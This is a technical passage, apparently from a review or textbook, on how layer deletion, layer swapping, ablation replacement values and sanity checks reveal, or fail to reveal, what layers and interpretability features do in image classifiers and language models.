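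The error rates below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The reset column is an average over all blocks except the first in each stage, so it leaves out the blocks most likely to be critical. For the last column, the researchers removed all of those later blocks and trained the remaining network.

| Images | Network | Intact | One block reset | Later blocks removed before training |
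|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

The last column repeats the same figure because all three networks shrink to the same one when you keep only the first block of each stage. On CIFAR-10, that short network does nearly as well as the full ones, so the later blocks hardly matter even together. On ImageNet, resetting a single block of ResNet-152 raises its error rate by only 0.68 percentage points on average, but the short network's error rate is about ten points higher than ResNet-152's, so blocks that seem dispensable one at a time can be necessary as a group.

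Joint resets led to the same conclusion. ResNet-152 performed poorly when Zhang and colleagues reset all its ambient blocks at once, but much better when they reset about half of them in a suitable pattern. Blocks also differ in ways the averages don't show. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, resets increased error by an average of 3.80 points, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points.

Zhang and colleagues left out batch normalisation and weight decay, two standard training techniques, to avoid extra influences on the weights. This made the networks less accurate than they could have been. With both techniques, ResNet-152's error on CIFAR-10 would have been 4.7%. The contrast between critical and ambient layers remained clear when they added the techniques back.

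The pattern within stages is consistent with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM heat maps were similar throughout the last stage of a deep ResNet. The agreement is only suggestive, because a block can matter little to accuracy and still change where the heat map peaks.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Language models also have a residual stream, and most of their layers can similarly be removed one at a time with little effect. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, using zero ablation, and swapped each pair of adjacent layers.

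The main result is that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy, measured by how often their top prediction matched the intact model's. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting it was catastrophic in every model. Without that layer, the models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one, which suggests that their predictions were very uncertain.

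Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table in which the model looks up a vector for each token. All later layers were trained with the first layer's output as part of their input, so removing it gives them activations unlike those they were trained on. They also say that the first layer depends only on the current token. This is true of its input at each position, but its output also depends on other tokens through attention.

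Deleting a layer from the middle of the network did little harm, and swapping two neighbouring layers there did even less. Results were similar on benchmarks for common sense, science questions and word prediction. If swapping layers 14 and 15 barely changes the output, neither can depend heavily on what the other has just added. When neighbouring layers work largely in parallel, a researcher who builds an explanation at layer 14 should also test layers 13 and 15 before attributing a result to layer 14 alone.

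*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, skipping an early layer severely hurt performance, but skipping any one middle layer did little harm. The paper also compared the directions of activations at different depths. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the activations fell into groups: the first layer on its own, the next three, a long middle stretch, and the last one or two. Activations within a group are similar partly because each layer adds a fairly small vector to a long one. The boundaries between groups are therefore more informative, especially as similar boundaries in the 7B model lined up with the results of skipping layers.

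Model families differ most at the end of the network. In some models, swapping the last two layers did about as much damage as disturbing the first layer, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the swap. Families also differ in how well they withstand larger changes. When Sun and colleagues changed whole stretches of layers, Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B lost more performance, particularly when the layers were reordered. Size seemed to matter less than family. Performance fell similarly in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters when the researchers skipped the same percentage of layers in each.

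### Replacing the middle layers with copies

The middle layers might be robust because they all do the same thing. Sun and colleagues tested this by disturbing a growing stretch of layers around the centre of Llama-2-7B and comparing several changes:

- skipping the stretch;
- running copies of the centre layer in place of every layer in it;
- running the layers in reverse or in random order;
- giving all the layers the same input and averaging their results.

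They rescaled each benchmark so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1, then took the median over five benchmarks. For example, on a benchmark of four-option questions where guessing gets 25% and the intact model gets 75%, a disturbed model that gets 50% would score 0.5.

Replacing layers with copies of the centre layer did the most damage by far, and the score quickly fell to the level of guessing. Skipping the same layers did much less harm, running them in parallel did less than skipping them, and reversing them did less still. A random order did the least damage of these changes. Its advantage over reversal makes sense if order matters somewhat, because a random order keeps any given pair of layers in its original sequence half of the time and a reversed order never does. Running the parallel layers three times, with the averaged result as the next input, also worked well.

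So the middle layers cannot be interchangeable, even though the model can do without a few of them. But the gap between copying and skipping is a poor measure of how different they are. In a run that affected five layers, skipping left the similarities between activations at different depths mostly unchanged. With copies, the activations drifted further at each step, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Adding the same features five times probably takes the activations out of the range that later layers can use.

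Researchers have also repeated layers while keeping all the others, with mixed results. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident, and benchmark scores improved when the repeated block was at about 80% to 90% of the depth. When Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama-2-7B two or three times, the model performed worse than normal.

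How much layers matter also depends on the task. In most of these experiments, scores fell especially fast on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, fell more slowly. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50 instead of $49.50.

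Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs its steps in order. Another possible reason is that a long written solution offers more chances for error. If each token independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, a 100-token solution would stay unchanged less than 1% of the time. Solution length can't be the full explanation, because ARC questions only require choosing an answer.

Sun and colleagues ran the same experiments on BERT-Large and got similar results. But the usual test procedure fine-tunes BERT on each task, which lets the altered model adapt. They therefore repeated the tests with BERT's own weights frozen, training only an added output layer.

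### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with other measurements and proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Damage from disturbing the first layers, and attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle |
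| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | The logit lens becomes more certain, and prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely tokens and leftover features | Suppression neurons increase, and feed-forward outputs grow |

For the detokenization stage, they looked for attention heads (separate attention computations that run side by side in a layer) that combine the pieces of a word. They compared sequences whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "shenanigans", with sequences whose last four tokens did not. One head near the start of Pythia-2.8B moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one. Early layers also attended mostly to nearby tokens, and deeper layers did so less. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that less attention to the last few tokens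 could mean either that a layer attends to more distant text or that it spreads its attention more widely.

The evidence for the feature engineering stage is weaker. Lad and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" in a robbery. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed below 65%, and guessing gives about 50%. They also cite work that located facts in middle layers, including the study by Meng and colleagues.

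Evidence for the later stages comes partly from neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds a vector $w_{out}$ to the residual stream, and $W_U w_{out}$ gives that vector's effect on the score of every possible next token. For the neurons of interest, most of these effects are close to zero. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, perhaps the names of months, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle of the network. Suppression neurons increased sharply near the end and eventually outnumbered prediction neurons.

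The logit lens's predictions change at about the same depth. They are very uncertain up to the middle of the model, and then both their uncertainty and their KL divergence from the final prediction fall. Belrose and colleagues showed that the lens can decode early activations incorrectly, so part of this change may come from the lens becoming reliable at that depth.

Deleting layers reveals a sensitive beginning and, in some models, a sensitive end, with a robust middle between them. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling falls within that middle, so deletion alone would not have suggested four stages. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow other routes. The abstract of their June 2025 revision calls the stages a "framework". The conference version, *Remarkable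 Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls them a "hypothesis" instead, which suits the evidence better.

They suggest that the middle layers are robust because several routes through the network support the same prediction, and because later layers may make up for a missing one (self-repair).

### What late layers do for current and future tokens

Deletion tests usually report one number per layer, so they don't show whether a layer matters because other layers build on its results or because it changes the output directly. Csordás and colleagues separated these in Llama-3.1-70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped a layer $s$ and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed. If $c_l = x_l - x_{l-1}$ is the contribution in the intact model and $\tilde{c}_l$ is the contribution with layer $s$ missing, the effect is

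$$\text{effect}(s, l) = \frac{\lVert c_l - \tilde{c}_l \rVert_2}{\lVert c_l \rVert_2}$$

If a later layer normally adds $(3, 4)$ but adds $(3, 1)$ after the skip, the effect is $3/5$, or 0.6. The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a layer might be needed only occasionally. One unusual token can produce a high value, so high values are less informative, but a low value is strong evidence that the later layer made little use of the skipped one.

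Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the computations of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later computations much less but affected the model's output about as much. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. The paper's abstract is less exact and says that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on output predictions in general.

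The abstract's description does fit predictions for later tokens. In another test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect only on the tokens after that position. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because one position can influence later ones only through attention in the layers that remain. But that decline would be gradual, whereas the measured effect dropped near the middle.

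A feature from the second half of the layers is therefore more likely to concern the token the model is about to write. The first half is a better place to look for information the model will need several sentences later. Those ten maths problems are weak evidence for a general rule, although the researchers report the main patterns in other Llama and Qwen models too.

They also replaced the activation of a single token at a single layer with an average activation, which removes the information specific to that token from that layer on. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this to tokens in an arithmetic problem affected the answer up to about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. All the numbers in the problem mattered up to roughly the same depth, including those needed only for the last step.

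If a model solved a problem step by step as the activations passed through its layers, harder problems should need later layers. To check this, Csordás and colleagues computed an average depth, weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on future tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

This depth score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small shift. The pattern is not inevitable for transformers, because small ones that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use greater depth for later steps in a few examples.

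### Effective depth

The point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction is called its effective depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, December 2025) compared three ways to locate this point in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

One measure uses the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream. A negative value suggests that the layer is removing what is already there, a positive value that it is strengthening it, and a value near zero that it is adding something new. Csordás and colleagues found that the sign changes abruptly from negative to positive near the middle of Llama-3.1-70B. Hu and colleagues use the point where the sign changes as the effective depth.

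Their other definitions use the logit lens. One picks the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half of its highest value. The other picks the first layer where the lens's five most likely tokens overlap with the model's final five by more than 0.3. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, the relative depths were:

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Token overlap |
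|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the ratio stays fairly stable as models grow, so larger models have more layers after the transition. This holds best for cosine similarity. But in the 32B model, 27% of the layers come after the effective depth when it is defined by cosine similarity, and only 5% when it is defined by token overlap. The claim that models underuse their depth is much weaker if the 5% figure is used.

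The layers after the transition are still useful, since late layers had a large effect on the current prediction in Csordás and colleagues' test. Deleting those layers and testing the result is therefore a much better way to decide whether a model can be shortened than relying on its effective depth.

Hu and colleagues also found that models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not have a greater effective depth than the ordinary versions. Measured by cosine similarity on GSM8K, the effective depth was layer 46 in Qwen2.5-32B and layer 42 in the corresponding reasoning model. In most models, effective depth also changed little as tasks got harder, from common-sense questions to a mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

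Some exceptions look like faults in the measure. In the 1.5B reasoning model, the KL definition gives layer 20 for the common-sense questions, layer 24 for the competition problems, and layer 1 for GSM8K. The other two definitions show no such jump. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially those based on the logit lens. A small bump in the KL curve can move its threshold crossing by many layers, so plotting the whole curve is worthwhile before choosing a layer from the result.

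## What a layer-deletion result does and does not show

Lad and colleagues found that deleting almost any single layer of a language model leaves most of its predictions unchanged. A layer may still matter when deleting it has little effect, because later layers may have made up for the loss, the test may have been too easy to reveal it, or another layer may supply the same information. A large drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean the layer is important either, because the value that replaces its output can itself disrupt the model.

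### Self-repair

A layer or attention head can raise the correct token's logit in two ways. It can add a vector that the output matrix turns into a higher score, which is its direct effect, or it can supply information that later layers use. Suppose a component's direct effect is 3. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 3. If the logit falls by only 1, later layers have made up the other 2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this as

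$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = (-1) - (-3) = 2$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's own direct effect. The same numbers can arise in two ways:

| | Component | One later component | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Backup, component removed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Suppression, intact | 3 | −2 | 7 | 8 |
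| Suppression, component removed | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the later component is a backup, it contributes only once the first is deleted, so the drop of 1 understates what the first was doing. If the later component suppresses the first, it was already cancelling 2 of the 3, so the drop of 1 is a fair measure of the first component's net contribution.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found signs of both in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport a named player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded the logit of the model's top answer. Removing a layer this way should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because it also disrupts later layers that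 use its output. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

In the published examples, after an earlier attention layer was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This compensation occurred even though DeepMind trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had attributed such compensation to dropout.

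Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several model families and found self-repair on ordinary text too. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely, from hardly any on some tokens to so much on others that the correct logit ended up higher than before the removal. They argue that partial repair will rarely hide the most important components, because a few matter far more than the rest, but that it can lead researchers to misjudge borderline ones.

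Some of the repair doesn't depend on any other component reacting. Before applying the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and all the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

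If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get it.

More recent work questions whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations by degrees and measured how much units in later layers contributed to the correct verdict. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves a neuron alone, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the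 true and false versions of the statement, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite version. The contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

With $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 at the midpoint and +3 at full reversal. The unit responds to its input in the same way throughout, but someone who only compared the model before and after an ablation would see it change from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might call it a backup.

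Of the 81 units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at the doses in between fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. These results are closer to the suppression case in the table than to the backup case. But the study covers one task with one-word answers, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output words concerned truth or falsity. The line also holds only between −1 and 1, and many smooth curves look straight over a short range.

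### What replaces the missing output

Every ablation puts something in place of the missing output, even if only zeros, and the choice changes the question:

| Replacement | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Nothing | Later layers receive activations unlike any in training |
| Mean over a set of inputs | Whatever is the same for all of them | No real input may produce the average |
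| Output on another input (resampling) | Whatever the two inputs share | It adds the other input's information, and single draws are noisy |
| Constant trained to do the least damage | Whatever fixed value helps most | It depends on the task used for training |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that resampling, like mean ablation, keeps what is constant across the chosen inputs. If all the reference texts are in English, for example, the mean can still give later layers the information that the text is English. A layer that detects the language would then look unimportant, even if the model depends on it.

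Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may resemble the output for a different input or conflict with what the other components provide. All replacements that are independent of the input delete the same information, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore train the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

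$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, so that the next word should be the other person's name. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, the damage under optimal ablation was 33% of the damage under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore exaggerated the typical component's importance about ninefold in this task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more components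 under zero ablation to maintain good performance.

The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues helps explain why zeroing can be so disruptive. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false version. The midpoint is 3, and for the true statement a replacement value $v$ gives a dose of $v - 3$. Replacing the activation with the mean, 3, gives a dose of 0 and removes the neuron's evidence either way. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −3, which is three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation. For a pair of statements with activations of 3.2 and 2.8, zero gives a much larger dose, −15, because the two activations are closer together.

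Setting channels to zero can do less damage than setting them to their mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found a significant difference of this kind in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that ReLU often sets channels to zero, so later layers receive many zeros during training.

Replacing a layer's output, even with a sensible value, moves the residual stream by some distance, and parts of a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks. They replaced the output of each block's attention or Mamba part with its mean. Then they applied a change of exactly the same size, but with its channels shuffled so that it no longer matched what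 the block had computed.

In the smallest model, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Over all 12 blocks, the average difference between the accuracy lost to real ablations and to shuffled changes was only about 0.02 points. Ranking these blocks by lost accuracy would therefore mostly show where the network is sensitive and reveal little about what each block computes. The shuffled control can detect a difference, since real and shuffled changes had clearly different effects on accuracy in seven of the 12 layers of DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer.

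### How the score changes the result

Whether a layer seems to matter can also depend on how the model gives its answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, in three ways:

| Scoring method | What it measures | Where removal did damage |
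|---|---|---|
| Option likelihood | Which answer option the model finds most probable | The earliest layers |
| Continuation likelihood | How probable the model finds each token of a continuation | The earliest layers |
| Generated answer | Whether the model writes out the right answer | Middle and deep layers as well |

For example, suppose the intact model gives option A a probability of 60%, B 20%, C 10% and D 5%. After a deletion, it gives them 6%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and the rest goes to other words. A is still the most likely option, so the option-likelihood score doesn't change. But if the model has to write its answer, it will usually start with one of the other words, and the scoring program may find no answer.

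Song and colleagues take the drop in performance on generated answers as a sign that deep layers support multi-step reasoning and coherence over long passages. This is plausible, but as the example shows, a model could also fail because it no longer writes its answer in the expected form. Counting unreadable answers would help distinguish these explanations.

The result matters for the claim that language models can do without many of their deep layers. Song and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024) and *ShortGPT* (Men and colleagues, 2024) among the work behind this view, and argue that such claims usually rest on narrow evaluations. Their own results fit the view when models are scored by likelihood, but not when they are scored on generated answers. Anyone who claims that deep layers are dispensable should therefore say which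 score the claim is based on.

The comparison with pruning is still indirect, because a pruned model loses many layers at once. Song and colleagues write in their abstract that under likelihood scoring "pruning most layers preserves performance". They plot accuracy against the position of the removed layer, so they seem to mean that, for most layers, removing that layer alone preserves performance, not that the model can lose most of its layers together.

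The effect of removing a layer depends on the task, even when the scoring method stays the same. Under likelihood scoring, removing an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 points on HellaSwag and up to 80 points on a key-value lookup test, while removing later layers changed little. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, the largest drop was only about 6 points, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy.

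### Removing several layers together

Suppose layers 14 and 15 both write the subject of a sentence into the residual stream, and later layers need only one copy. Deleting either layer alone then doesn't hurt performance, but deleting both loses the subject. Deleting the layers only one at a time would suggest that the model needs neither.

Kousar and Zia measured how much single ablations can miss. In the smallest MambaVision model, they compared the losses from ablating blocks one at a time with the loss from ablating all blocks of a type together:

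| Ablated blocks | Sum of the single losses | Loss when ablated together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 points | 3.90 points | 3.7 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 points | 20.58 points | 7.0 |

Across three model sizes, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Any set of large changes would cause some of this extra damage, particularly if they push the residual stream in similar directions. Shuffled changes with the same sizes and the same alignment between blocks had ratios of 1.4 to 2.5, so most of the extra damage depended on what the blocks computed.

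Testing only pairs of layers would have missed most of this. For nine of the 66 possible pairs in the smallest model, deleting both layers did significantly more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. The researchers ran the shuffled control on the four strongest pairs, and in three of them it reproduced nearly all of the extra damage.

The exact ratios may not hold for other networks, but Sun and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B and Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-152 support the same general conclusion.

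A model with 32 layers has 31 pairs of neighbours, 496 pairs in total and more than four billion possible sets of layers, which is too many to test. A practical choice is to test each layer with its neighbours, then the whole group that the conclusion is about. Researchers who suspect self-repair can also remove a layer together with its likely backup. If removing layer 18 lowers the logit by 1, removing layer 20 lowers it by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 4, the extra 2.5 beyond the sum of the separate effects is consistent with a backup. They would still need a size-matched control, because the combined effect of two large changes can exceed that sum for other reasons.

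### Robust layers can be readable

Middle layers are often the best to probe and also among the safest to delete. These findings are compatible because deleting a layer, such as layer 16, removes only what that layer adds, while a probe on its output can also read what earlier layers left in the residual stream.

A critical layer can also be hard to interpret. The first layer of a language model is critical, yet the logit lens shows little of use there. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, removing early layers changed the output greatly, even though those layers had almost no direct effect on it. They influenced the output through later layers, so applying the output matrix to what they add would not reveal their role.

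A clear label can even suggest the wrong role for a unit. Ahmad and colleagues chose their units because the output matrix linked them to words for truth or falsity. In the intact models, some of these units had no effect on the verdict, and others worked against the correct verdict. A small deletion effect therefore doesn't justify leaving a layer out of a probe sweep, nor does a large one imply that the layer has clear features.

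### A minimum reporting standard

Kousar and Zia offer a checklist for networks that mix different types of block. For a claim about deleting one layer of any network, a report should at least do the following:

1. Name the part removed (attention, feed-forward or both) and the token positions affected, and say whether the model had any training afterwards.
2. State the replacement value and the inputs behind it, then repeat the main result with a second kind of replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.
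3. Compare the damage with that of several random changes of the same size at the same place. A single random change can mislead. For the first block of Swin-T, another vision transformer, the gap between real and shuffled damage was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 with the average of ten.
4. For a language model, report both a likelihood score and a score for generated answers, with the share of answers that the scoring program could not read.
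5. Give a confidence interval for the change on the same inputs, and allow for the number of layers tested. If a deletion breaks 15 of 500 answers and fixes 10, the net loss is one percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of three points to a gain of one. To claim that a layer has no effect, set the largest negligible loss in advance and show that the whole interval stays within it.
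6. Report the component's direct effect next to the total change in the logit, so that readers can see possible self-repair.
7. Remove the layer together with its neighbours, and with any larger group that the conclusion mentions.
8. Limit the conclusion to the conditions of the test. An experiment might support the statement "With the other 31 layers in place, replacing layer 14's output with its mean lowers MMLU accuracy by less than one point under likelihood scoring." It would not support "Layer 14 does little."

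## Testing whether an explanation is stable in an unchanged model

A deletion test measures how much a model depends on a layer, not whether an explanation built from that layer is stable. Suppose 40% of an SAE's features disappear when a researcher retrains it on the same model with another random seed. If 40% also disappear after fine-tuning the model, that is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

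| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Input and explanation method | The model's weights | The explanation hardly changes |
| Random seed | Model, layer and training data | The starting point of the explanation's own training | Features have no counterpart in the second run |
| Small input change | Model, layer and explanation | The input, in a way that should not matter | The heat map moves, or the feature stops responding |
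| Neighbouring layer | Model and data | The layer | The feature is missing, or the direction has the opposite effect |

With random weights, the explanation should change, because the computation it described no longer exists. In the other tests it should stay the same.

### Heat maps from a network with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random values, one block at a time, through 17 blocks from the output towards the input. After each block, they recomputed the heat map and compared it with the original.

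The plain gradient map shows how strongly each pixel affects the class score. It changed when the network's weights were randomized, but the map from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. An edge detector would likewise outline a bird in a photograph whatever the weights were, and the neat outline would look like a sensible explanation.

The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. For some methods, the maps still looked similar after randomisation, and their rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A picture of absolute values looks the same if half of the pixels switch from supporting the class to opposing it, even though the explanation is now very different.

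A second version of the test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a network trained on random labels cannot have learned anything meaningful about the original task, so its heat maps should not highlight the parts of an image that matter for that task. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that multiplying the gradient by the input fails this test on handwritten digits, since the heat map still displayed a clear 3. One likely reason is that if background pixels have the value zero, the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape comes from the image and not from the network.

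Neither version can show that an explanation is right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy, and a program that drew a new random map every time would pass it perfectly.

A partial failure is also hard to interpret, because randomising from the top down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. A channel that responds strongly to the bird's outline will still do so after the layers above it are randomised, and its large values will probably still influence the output. A faithful map of this partly randomised network could therefore resemble the original. A clearer test would randomise every layer at once, keep the signs, and measure how similar the maps of two different random networks are. That similarity comes from the image and the architecture alone, so it gives a baseline for judging the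 trained network's map.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to produce its own heat maps. The maps changed greatly once all of HiT's blocks were randomized, which rules out the edge-detector problem for this model. However, the paper reports absolute correlations, which can't show whether a map has changed sign.

### Interpretable features in a random transformer

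SAEs have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had autointerpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs from the trained models, although the random models had learned nothing about language.

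A random transformer can still yield recognisable features because its activations depend on its input. Every occurrence of "lock" starts from the same vector, so its activations tend to resemble one another even after several random layers. An SAE can then learn a feature for that word, and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models and direct measures of how abstract the features are, because a feature for a single word is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

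Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In their baselines, random values fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activations. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Score | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
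| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct its data well and produce convincing descriptions even when its features are mostly wrong. An SAE's score at one layer means little without the score of a random baseline at the same layer.

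### How to match features across two seeds

Retraining the SAE tests more directly whether its features are reproducible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other, so they first had to match the features between the two SAEs.

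They computed the cosine similarity between every feature direction in the first SAE and every direction in the second, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that each SAE has two features with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If we match each feature to its nearest neighbour, A1 and A2 both get B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because $0.80 + 0.90$ is more than $0.95 + 0.30$. With real SAEs, the two methods give nearly the same set of shared features.

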